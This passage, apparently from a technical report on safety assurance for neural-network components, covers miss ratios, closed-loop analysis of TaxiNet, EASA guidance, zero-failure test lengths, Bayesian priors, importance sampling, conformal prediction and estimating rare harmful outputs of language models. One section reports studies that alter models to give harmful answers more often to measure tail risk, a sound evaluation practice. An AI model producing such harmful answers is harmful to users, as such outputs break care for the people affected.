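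One of Pai's requirements limits the share of misses within a sequence to 0.187, which he calls the tolerable miss ratio. He calculates it by adding one standard deviation to the average under the binomial model, so it also assumes that misses are independent. Applied to each approach separately, it would allow at most two misses in 12 images. Even a network with independent misses at exactly the permitted rate would exceed that limit in 11% of approaches.

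### From measured errors to system behaviour

Engineers can also start from a finished network, measure its errors and calculate how those errors affect the system. For the sign detector, they mainly need to count misses within an approach, since its reports don't change the aircraft's path until a warning sounds. A network that helps steer is harder to analyse because its output moves the aircraft, and the aircraft's new position determines the next image. Engineers call this a closed loop.

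One way to analyse a closed loop is to replace the camera and the network with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of the network reporting each possible position for each true position. The analyst combines this table with a description of the controller and the vehicle to form a Markov model, which is a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them, where the next state depends only on the present one. The analyst can then calculate how often the vehicle reaches a dangerous state.

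*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies this approach to TaxiNet, a network that uses camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. The study sorts distance into five bands, one in the centre and two on each side, and heading into three classes. On 11,108 test images, TaxiNet's output was in the correct distance band 62.39% of the time and the correct heading class 69.99% of the time.

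The averages hide a bias. The next table combines the study's counts for the two bands on each side, here called A and B.

| True position | Images | Reported on side A | Reported in centre | Reported on side B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | 3,091 | 40.4% | 59.5% | 0.1% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 1.0% | 84.2% | 14.8% |
| Side B | 3,933 | 0.1% | 32.3% | 67.6% |

TaxiNet's position estimates were often too far towards side B. It classified 15% of centred aircraft as being on side B, and well over half of the aircraft on side A as centred. A controller that relied on these estimates would tend to steer the aircraft towards side A and then leave it there.

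A simple invented controller shows the effect. At each step it moves the aircraft one position away from the reported side, and it does nothing if the network reports the centre. There is no wind, and the rare reports of the opposite side have no effect. In the long run, the aircraft must move from the centre to each side as often as it returns, which gives two equations:

share on A × 0.404 = share in centre × 0.148

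share on B × 0.676 = share in centre × 0.010

Since the shares add up to 1, the aircraft spends about 72% of its time in the centre, 27% on side A and 1% on side B. In the test images, the shares were 37%, 28% and 35%. The network's errors have changed its operational profile. For these three positions, its accuracy rises from 66% on the test images to 72% in the closed loop, even though the aircraft spends more than a quarter of its time on the wrong side of the centreline. An engineer could not have inferred these results from the accuracy alone, because they depend on the direction of the errors and on how the controller responds to them.

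The study also gives figures for images that pass a run-time check, which screens out doubtful inputs during operation. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed. In the outermost band on side A, the figures imply that the check rejected 68 of 398 images, 67 of which the network had put in the wrong band. But 230 of the network's 297 errors in that band still passed. The benefit of the 68 rejections depends on how the rest of the system responds. The aircraft could stop, give control to the pilot or continue on the last accepted estimate, and each choice would need its own transitions in the Markov model.

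### Errors that persist

A model like this draws a new error at every step, based only on the current position. If the aircraft is on side A, the probability that the controller fails to correct it is about 0.6 at each step, so the probability of ten uncorrected steps in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

On a real taxiway, worn paint or a long shadow could make the network report the centre repeatedly as the aircraft drives past. If every such error lasted for ten steps, the probability of ten uncorrected steps would be about 60%, a hundred times the earlier figure. The confusion matrix would be the same in both cases because it counts images regardless of their order.

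When errors persist, a calculation that assumes they are independent can overestimate the risk as well as underestimate it. For example, a car's detector might make 36 errors an hour, all of them false reports of an obstacle that make the car brake. The car brakes unnecessarily 36 times if the errors are isolated, but only three times, for longer each time, if they come in runs of 12. The analyst has to know whether single errors or long runs cause the harm.

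Analysts can give the model some memory by adding states, for example to record whether the previous report was wrong, and measuring a separate error rate for each case. This captures the tendency of one error to follow another, but not errors caused by a shadow that covers a fixed stretch of taxiway. Recording whether each of the last ten reports was right or wrong would require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, histories for every position. TaxiNet's test set has only 398 images from the outermost band on side A, so most of those histories would have no data.

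Alternatively, analysts can model the cause as a state, for example by dividing the taxiway into shaded and unshaded stretches with different error rates. This needs far less data but works only for identified causes. For other causes, they need recorded or simulated sequences long enough to contain whole episodes of error. The number of independent episodes then limits what they can conclude, however many images each episode contains.

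### Aviation guidance on error measures

European aviation guidance already asks developers to connect a network's errors with system safety. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), the second issue of a concept paper, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Where a system needs a quantitative safety assessment, EASA expects developers to use performance metrics to estimate conservatively the probability of each failure mode, or way the learned component can fail.

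EASA suggests a series of steps for this. The developer lists the failure modes, chooses metrics that reflect them and works out how the metrics translate into probabilities. Because a network usually performs worse on new data than on its training data, the developer then estimates this difference, called the generalisation gap, and adds a margin for it. The developer next calculates how post-processing, such as Pai's confirmation rule, changes the probabilities. Finally, the developer looks for conditions in which errors are concentrated and finds ways to reduce their effect.

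EASA warns developers to take into account that error estimates of this kind are averages. It also acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation. When engineers duplicate a function in separate items to improve reliability, EASA wants them to check that the items' errors are uncorrelated. Pai's 12 images are also a form of duplication, though over time and within one network, and the low-sun example shows that they need the same check.

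Other work addresses parts of the procedure. *AI Safety*, a paper responding to EASA's guidance, relates a two-class classifier's performance metrics directly to its failure modes. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) report in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* on a network that detects other aircraft, the subject of a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight software. They include the tracking and filtering of the network's outputs and the monitoring of its inputs in the safety assessment. They also stress that developers must not lose performance guarantees when they move a network from training computers to onboard hardware.

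None of EASA's guidance on machine learning has yet become a final rule. In November 2025 the agency published its first proposed regulations, NPA 2025-07, as part of a rulemaking based on the 2024 guidance. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not responded to the comments in September. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, but it had not appeared by the time of Ryan's article.

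EASA (2026) has proposed a third issue of its guidance, open for comment until 12 August 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent during operation. Such systems often work in a closed loop, where a confusion matrix from a fixed set of images is least informative about the system's behaviour.

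SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics, are also writing a joint industry standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the joint committee expected to publish in June 2026, according to its presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

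Both EASA and the draft standard keep networks out of the most critical functions for now. EASA initially accepts no learned component at development assurance level A or B, the two strictest levels, and the draft stops at level C. The draft's first issue covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples and do not continue to learn in service. Pai's warning system, with its minor failure condition, is well within these limits. For catastrophic conditions, the FAA sets a target on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, a million times stricter than the 10⁻³ Pai starts from.

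The experts writing the standard have disagreed about whether a network has a failure rate. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, told the System Safety Mailing List that opinion was split in the same way as for conventional software. He thought EASA contradicted itself by accepting failure rates for networks while rejecting them for other software. EASA's position is inconsistent as a claim about whether such a probability exists, but it makes more sense as a rule about evidence. Developers can trace each line of conventional code to a requirement but cannot do this for a network's learned weights, so assessors have to rely more on measured performance.

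The committee's presentation contains both views. It describes a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified", which leaves no room for a failure rate. It also states that safety in machine learning is synonymous with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of errors. The two statements are compatible if a "correct" model is one that stays within its permitted errors. Much then depends on how engineers set the threshold. A threshold for single images, such as Pai's 0.1, would qualify a network even if all its errors fell on the same sign.

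## Estimating small failure probabilities from tests

Pai's sign detector must miss no more than 2 signs in 10,000. A component that meets this target will miss very few signs in any affordable test, and often none. Engineers therefore need to know how many demands it must handle without failure before they can claim that its failure probability is low enough.

### How long a clean test has to be

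If a component fails with probability p on each demand and the demands are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A bad component can be lucky, so engineers choose a small risk α of being misled and require (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and taking logarithms gives:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(α) / p

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the test needs about 3/p demands. Pai's target requires about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign. Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for any test result, would require 46 million approaches for a tolerance of 0.0002.

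For a component that runs continuously with failure rate λ, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and the same steps give t ≥ −ln(α)/λ. Showing that the rate is below one failure in ten million hours therefore takes about 30 million hours of testing without a failure, or 3,400 years with a single unit.

The 95% means that a component with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in twenty. The probability that a passing component is bad also depends on what share of the tested components are bad, which the formula leaves out.

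The test can also reject good components. One that misses 1 sign in 10,000, half the rate Pai allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a miss. A component needs a miss rate about 28 times lower than the target to have a 90% chance of passing. Engineers can decide in advance to allow one miss, but then they need about 23,700 approaches, or about 31,500 if they allow two.

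A network retrained to correct a fault found in testing needs a new test, as a corrected program does, because retraining can change the weights that produced its correct answers. The new test needs new demands, because once developers train the network on the demands it failed, they can no longer use those demands to measure its performance.

Testing also requires knowing the right answer for each demand. Suppose the people who label the images overlook half of the signs that the network misses, because both have trouble with the same faded paint. A test of 15,000 approaches with no recorded misses then supports an upper limit of 4 missed signs in 10,000 instead of 2.

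### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Aviation requires far lower failure rates for its most critical functions, and two papers published in 1993 argued that testing cannot demonstrate them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail on average once in ten billion hours, so testers would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies at once for 114 years, to expect a single failure.

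Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is a reliability growth model, which predicts future failure rates from the improvement seen while testers find and fix bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. They extended this trend and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years.

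The other shortcut is to test faster than real time, which works for a system that receives few inputs. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years fall to 1.3 years. But a flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so its tests can't run much faster than real time.

A neural network falls between these cases. A computer can run an obstacle detector on recorded images much faster than a camera filmed them, but every new encounter has to happen on a road first. If a car has two encounters an hour and is allowed to fail once in ten million hours, its detector must handle 60 million encounters without a failure. Collecting them takes the same 30 million hours of driving.

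In the other paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derived:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, this observer should assign a 99% probability to ten more failure-free hours, but only 50% to another 1,000. A 50% probability of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants a 50% probability of a million failure-free hours must have nearly that much confidence before testing begins.

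Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364.

Some engineers have used these arguments to defend certification without a number, since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ anyway. Littlewood and Strigini drew the opposite conclusion in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper. They argued that finding limited grounds for confidence in a system is useful, because regulators can then decide openly whether to accept the risk. They also denied having set a fixed limit at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, though other authors often claim they did. The limit depends on how much testing a project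 can carry out.

It also moves as technology improves. By 2011 computers were fast and cheap enough to simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the main doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each answer is right.

Standards and later work still allow numerical failure rates to be estimated from tests when the required reliability is moderate. Daniels and Tudor note that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the upper end of the SIL 4 range, would take 300 million hours of testing without a failure. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures,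 though not tightly enough for avionics. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

Direct testing can support Pai's figure of 2 in 10,000, but it requires 15,000 approaches. Engineers who need a lower figure, or who cannot run that many approaches, have to use other information as well.

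### Dividing the inputs into cells

One source of information is how a network behaves on small variations of an input whose right answer is already known. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use it to estimate the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. Their method has four steps:

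1. Divide the input space into small cells. In the image data sets that earlier researchers studied, inputs of different classes always lay some minimum distance apart. If the cells are smaller than that distance, all inputs in a cell should share one correct label.
2. Estimate how much of the operational profile falls in each cell. The method places a smooth bump of probability on every collected data point and adds the bumps up, a technique called kernel density estimation.
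3. Draw random inputs within each cell and count how often the network gives the wrong label.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of the profile, and add the results.

The last step applies the earlier definition of failure probability to cells instead of single inputs. Suppose three cells receive 70%, 25% and 5% of the inputs and have error rates of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.1. Weighting each error rate by its cell's share of the inputs gives a total of 0.0007 + 0.001 + 0.005 = 0.0067. The rarest cell contributes about three quarters of this total, so developers should look there first.

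Dong and colleagues first tried the method on three artificial data sets, each made of points in a square that belong to one of two classes. The smallest number of cells was 62,500.

| Data set | Error on test points | Estimate from cells | Upper bound at 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% | 0.53% |

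These results are a reason to worry about using the estimate in a fault tree. If the test points come from the operational profile, as the method requires of its data, their error rate estimates the same quantity as the cells do. Yet the error rate is above the upper bound in every row, and almost ten times the bound for the sparse data.

Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to robust models. Another possible explanation is that when a cell contains no labelled point, the method treats the network's own most frequent answer as correct. A network that is wrong throughout such a cell therefore gets a perfect score there. Sparse data leave more cells without a labelled point, which would explain why the gap is widest in that row.

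The bounds are also implausibly tight. They equal the estimate plus 1.96 times the published variance, but the formula uses the square root of the variance. Unless the published variances are really standard deviations, the bound for the main example should be about 0.88%, which is still below the test error.

Images cause a more basic difficulty because a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and splitting the range of each in two would already produce 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers and estimate the profile in that smaller space. They then test the classifier on small variations of a random sample of the collected images, and weight each result by how common that kind of image is. This makes the work manageable, but the sample no longer covers regions that contain no collected image,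 so the estimate omits any kind of obstacle that is missing from the data.

They applied this version in two case studies. One involved a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipes and other equipment and has to keep a safe distance from them. A fault tree connected misclassified objects to the loss of that distance. Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs altered to mislead it, made the robot's detector more robust and lowered its estimated failure probability.

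The other was a physical ground vehicle that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced its detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the network less reliable overall.

The method rests on seven assumptions. One is that the cells' error rates and their shares of the profile are independent unknowns, which Dong and colleagues concede is hard to justify. The method gives more detail than a single test score for comparing two versions of a network or finding weak regions. It is much weaker evidence for a failure probability such as 2 in 10,000, because its estimates disagree with direct tests even on simple two-dimensional data.

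### What prior evidence can buy

Before a component's final test, engineers have usually reviewed its training data, measured its accuracy and perhaps proved that small changes to some inputs do not alter its answers. A Bayesian analysis can take this knowledge into account, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible value of p, and few engineers could defend one. When a test produces no failures, the result can depend largely on a prior whose shape someone chose for convenience.

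Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure probability p is no higher than some value. The analyst then finds the prior that fits this belief and leads to the worst conclusion, and reports that conclusion.

Suppose engineers are 80% confident that the sign detector misses no more than 1 sign in 50,000, ten times better than Pai's target. The worst prior puts the whole 80% at exactly 1 in 50,000 and the other 20% just above 2 in 10,000, where a bad component is hardest to expose. After n clean approaches:

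P(target met) ≥ 0.8a / (0.8a + 0.2b), where a = (1 − 0.00002)ⁿ and b = (1 − 0.0002)ⁿ

The guaranteed probability reaches 95% after about 8,700 approaches. Other levels of initial confidence give:

| Confidence in 1 in 50,000 before the test | Clean approaches needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16,400 |
| 80% | 8,700 |
| 90% | 4,200 |
| 95% | 0 |

Good prior evidence can thus reduce the testing by more than two thirds, while weak evidence gives no reduction from the 15,000 of the simple formula. The two figures don't mean quite the same thing, because the Bayesian one is a probability that the target is met. The prior belief also has to be about a failure probability lower than the target. If engineers are 80% confident only that the detector meets the target itself, the remaining 20% could lie just above it, and no number of failure-free approaches will raise the guaranteed probability that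 the target is met.

At very low failure rates, prior confidence doesn't shorten the test enough to help. For a limit of one failure in ten million hours, being 90% confident beforehand that the rate is ten times lower reduces the test from 30 million hours to about 8 million.

The 90% also needs support, and Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much a developer's record can provide. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in a row justify 90%, but only if someone has shown that each of the eight products reached the required level. Showing this takes the long tests that the developer hoped to avoid.

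For conventional software, engineers can sometimes argue that a simple program contains no faults. Zhao and colleagues look for an equivalent in the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a task. It is above zero when, for instance, people disagree about the right label. Even a perfectly trained network would have this error rate, which may exceed the safety target on a difficult task.

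Zhao and colleagues list two further conditions as open problems: that demands are independent and that the profile stays constant. They suggest that dependence matters little when failures are rare, but ask for more research. The low-sun example shows that it is unsafe to assume this when each demand is a single video frame.

### Making rare failures more common

Engineers can also use importance sampling, in which they choose test inputs so that failures occur more often and then correct for that choice. If input x has probability p(x) in use and q(x) in the test, they weight each failure by p(x)/q(x).

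In the earlier low-sun example, 2% of signs were in low sun. The component missed 39% of those and almost none of the others. A test of 1,000 ordinary approaches would include about 20 in low sun and about 8 misses. If engineers instead take half of the 1,000 approaches from low sun, they see about 194 misses and give each a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. The estimate is 194 × 0.04 / 1,000, or about 0.008, as before. Ordinary sampling would need about 25 times as many approaches to reach the same precision.

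But the engineers had to know about low sun. If the component also failed on a rare type of sign that nobody had thought of, the other 500 approaches would be less likely to reveal that failure than an ordinary test of 1,000. They also had to know that low sun occurs at 2% of signs. An error in that figure carries over directly to the estimate.

Language models are convenient for this work because researchers can calculate the probability of a text. Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced the problem for these models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They took three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and defined eight ways to generate random input text. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output. They selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they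 had measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token. Another split the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs. This yielded about 4.3 billion artificial cases from 65,536 real ones, but it treated the two parts as independent. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

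That ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero, for which their score is undefined. They therefore adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. They devised a score that is defined at zero and repeated the comparison without the adjustment.

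They also added a method based on multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. If one case in ten passes each stage, nine stages lead to an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, and each stage needs only a modest sample. The importance sampling estimates were often zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. The splitting method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

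The best method depended on how much weight underestimates received relative to overestimates. When the two counted about equally, the new method performed best for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied for the other. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method performed best because it tended to overestimate. An estimate of zero is the most dangerous result for a fault tree because it removes the component from the calculation.

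### Rare answers from larger models

These experiments concerned single tokens from tiny models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often larger models give a harmful answer to a fixed request. This is q(x), the failure probability on one input, in the earlier formula for models that sample their outputs.

Small tests missed much of the risk. An 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most probable next token. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

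To avoid sampling 10,000 times, Angell and colleagues altered each model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered version and reweighted the results to correct for the change. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer.

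An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and at such low rates its mistakes can dominate the estimate. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, ordinary sampling would overestimate a true rate of 10⁻⁴ by a factor of about eleven. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one wording is a poor guide to a model's failure probability in use.

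In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of requests to try to predict how likely the riskiest request in a much larger set is to produce an unwanted behaviour. They measure this probability for each sampled request and look at how the highest values grow as the sample gets larger. In their model, which is motivated by extreme value theory (the branch of statistics that deals with maxima), each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor.

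For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 typically has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be about −2.7 for 10,000 requests and −1.8 for 100,000. The latter is a probability of about 1.7%. The forecast is sensitive to its starting values. If the figure for 1,000 requests were 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead, the forecast for 100,000 would drop to about 0.3%.

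Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to only the ten highest values in each sample. In tests on misuse, they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were below the true value. This accuracy is useful to a developer judging whether a problem will appear after release, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety target, especially when about a third of the forecasts underestimate the risk.

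The forecasts by Jones and colleagues also require the test requests to come from the same distribution as the requests in use. The forecasts extend a trend already visible in the sample, so they leave out the risk from any type of request that the sample doesn't include.

### What a fleet's record says about one network

A fleet in service avoids some of these problems because it operates under the real operational profile, and people usually notice a serious crash without labelling any images. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026).

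This is far more evidence than any test track could provide, but the formula still limits how low a failure rate it can support. If a type of accident had never happened in 270 million miles, its rate would be below about one in 90 million miles at 95% confidence. If the cars averaged 20 miles per hour, they would have driven for 13.5 million hours, less than half of the 30 million failure-free hours needed to support a limit of one failure in ten million hours.

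The record describes the whole car, together with the behaviour of everyone around it. A missed pedestrian leaves no trace in the crash figures if another sensor detects her or she steps back. For an obstacle detector:

crashes caused by misses = encounters × P(miss) × P(crash given a miss)

Suppose a fleet encounters one obstacle per mile and has one injury crash per million miles, always because the detector missed an obstacle. If one miss in ten leads to a crash, the detector misses one obstacle in 100,000. If one miss in 1,000 leads to a crash, it misses one obstacle in 1,000. The crash record is the same in both cases, but an engineer who moved the second detector to a car with fewer sensors could get a very different crash rate. The record does limit the harm the detector causes in this car, since that harm cannot exceed the total.

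Software updates weaken even this limit, because a total collected over several years may combine several versions of a network.

Crash statistics omit failures that don't cause a crash, so they can't show whether such a failure arose because a network misread the scene or because the planning software responded badly to a correct reading. In November 2026, for example, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

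Fleet operation can still support component testing by supplying the demands that a test needs. If each car has two encounters an hour, 1,000 cars record 15,000 encounters in 7.5 hours. Engineers can label those recordings and run a new version of the detector on them before it controls a car. They should collect the recordings over many months, though, because cars driving on the same afternoon may all have the same weather.

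## What a conformal prediction guarantee says about failure

Conformal prediction lets engineers choose an acceptable error rate in advance, whereas a test measures how often a finished network fails. The component returns a prediction set, such as {stop sign, give-way sign}, instead of a single label, and the method widens these sets until they meet the chosen rate. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label, and the permitted error, α, is the accepted probability that it does not.

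Conformal prediction works with any network and makes no assumption about the shape of the operational profile. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey of its uses in autonomous systems, calls the permitted error a "failure probability", but failure here only means that a prediction set left out the true answer. Whether anyone comes to harm depends on what the rest of the system does with the set, so a fault tree can't use the permitted error on its own as the probability of harm.

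### From calibration scores to a prediction set

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in their survey *Conformal Prediction*. Engineers set aside n labelled examples that the network did not see in training, called the calibration data, and then take three steps:

1. Give each calibration example a score for how badly the network's output fits the true label. A common score is 1 minus the probability the network assigns to that label.
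2. Sort the scores and take the kth smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new input, work out the score that each possible label would have, and put every label whose score does not exceed the threshold into the set.

Suppose the engineers have 999 images of traffic signs and permit an error of 1%. Then k is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If that score is 0.93, the set includes every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.07. For a new image, the network might give 0.80 to a stop sign, 0.12 to a give-way sign, 0.05 to a speed limit sign and 0.03 to a no-entry sign, so the set is {stop sign, give-way sign}.

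The proof that this set has the promised coverage needs only exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the data stays the same when their order changes. Independent draws from a single operational profile are exchangeable. Take the score of the new image's true label and rank it together with the 999 calibration scores. Since every order is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, if there are no ties. The true label enters the set exactly when its score is no higher than the 990th smallest calibration score, which means that it takes one of the first 990 places. Therefore:

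P(true label in set) = k / (n + 1) = 990 / 1,000 = 0.99

Ties can only raise this figure. The same argument works for very different scores. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies it to the distance between a new data point and its nearest neighbour.

The network must not have trained on the calibration images, because it would fit them unusually well and their scores would be too low. Zhou and colleagues also describe versions that use the same data for training and calibration. One, full conformal prediction, refits the model for every candidate label, which is rarely practical for a large network. Another, jackknife+, guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, which doubles the permitted error.

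The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the network. Even a network that guesses at random reaches 99% coverage, with sets that contain nearly every label. Without tied scores, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), so a better network, once recalibrated, produces smaller sets but misses the true label about as often as before. Engineers who want fewer misses have to choose a smaller α.

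### How the true error varies

The 99% is an average over the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. Once they fix a threshold, the component has one true error under the operational profile, which may be above or below 1%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, if the scores have no ties, this error follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets, with parameters α(n + 1) and (1 − α)(n + 1). The distribution has mean α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2).

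With 999 calibration points, this gives:

| Permitted error | Rank of threshold | True error in the middle 90% of calibration sets | Calibration sets with a true error above the permitted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900th | 8.5% to 11.6% | 49% |
| 1% | 990th | 0.5% to 1.6% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 999th | 0.005% to 0.3% | 37% |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes. That is reasonable when the permitted error is 10%, but when it is 0.1%, the true error can be three times that.

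Engineers can guard against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a higher threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger. If the threshold is the kth smallest score, the chance that the true error exceeds α equals the chance of at most n − k misses in n demands when each demand has a miss probability of α. With the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th, the true error exceeds 1% in about 3% of calibration sets.

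Guaranteeing a small error probability still takes many calibration points. The second step uses the kth smallest of n scores, so k cannot exceed n, which requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. For a permitted error of 1 in 10,000, the engineers need at least 9,999 calibration points. With fewer, they have no valid threshold, and every prediction set has to contain every label. With exactly 9,999, the threshold is the highest score, and the true error still exceeds 1 in 10,000 in 37% of calibration sets. To be 95% confident that it does not, they need about 30,000 points.

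That is the same 3/p as in a test without failures, because when the threshold is the highest calibration score, the component has by construction handled all n calibration demands without a miss. Pai's target of 2 missed signs in 10,000 would again take about 15,000 approaches, so conformal prediction saves no data. Unlike a test, calibration cannot reject a network, because it always produces a threshold. The engineers then find out whether the sets are small enough to be useful.

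All these numbers are counts of exchangeable examples. Suppose the engineers take 996 images from 83 approaches to a sign, and the 12 images from each approach are so alike that they get the same score. The engineers effectively have 83 calibration points, fewer than the 99 that a 1% error requires. Averaged over calibration sets, the error for a new approach is 1/84, or about 1.2%, but in 8% of calibration sets the true error exceeds 3%. That would almost never happen with 996 independent images.

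### Coverage in a particular situation

Neither the average guarantee nor the stricter one for a given calibration set limits the error rate in a particular situation. Suppose a car encounters 90% of its road signs by day, and the component that reads them does worse in the dark, like the detector described earlier. Its error rate could be 0.2% by day and 8.2% at night and still meet a guaranteed overall rate of 1%.

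The same problem arises between classes, where it can make a guarantee worthless. If only one image in 100 contains a No Entry sign, a component that always returns {no sign} has 99% coverage but misses every sign. Pai's target concerns approaches where there is a sign to miss, so the analyst needs class-conditional coverage. Engineers obtain this by calibrating the threshold for "sign" only on images that contain one.

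Each class or situation then needs its own calibration data, with at least 99 examples for an error of 1% and 9,999 for an error of 1 in 10,000. Sixty combinations of weather, light and road type would need about 600,000 examples at the stricter level. Rare classes may not have enough examples. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes the trade-off in plant identification, where some species have very few photographs. Standard conformal prediction gives small prediction sets but often covers some species poorly, while methods that aim to cover every species well can return sets too long for an enthusiast to look through.

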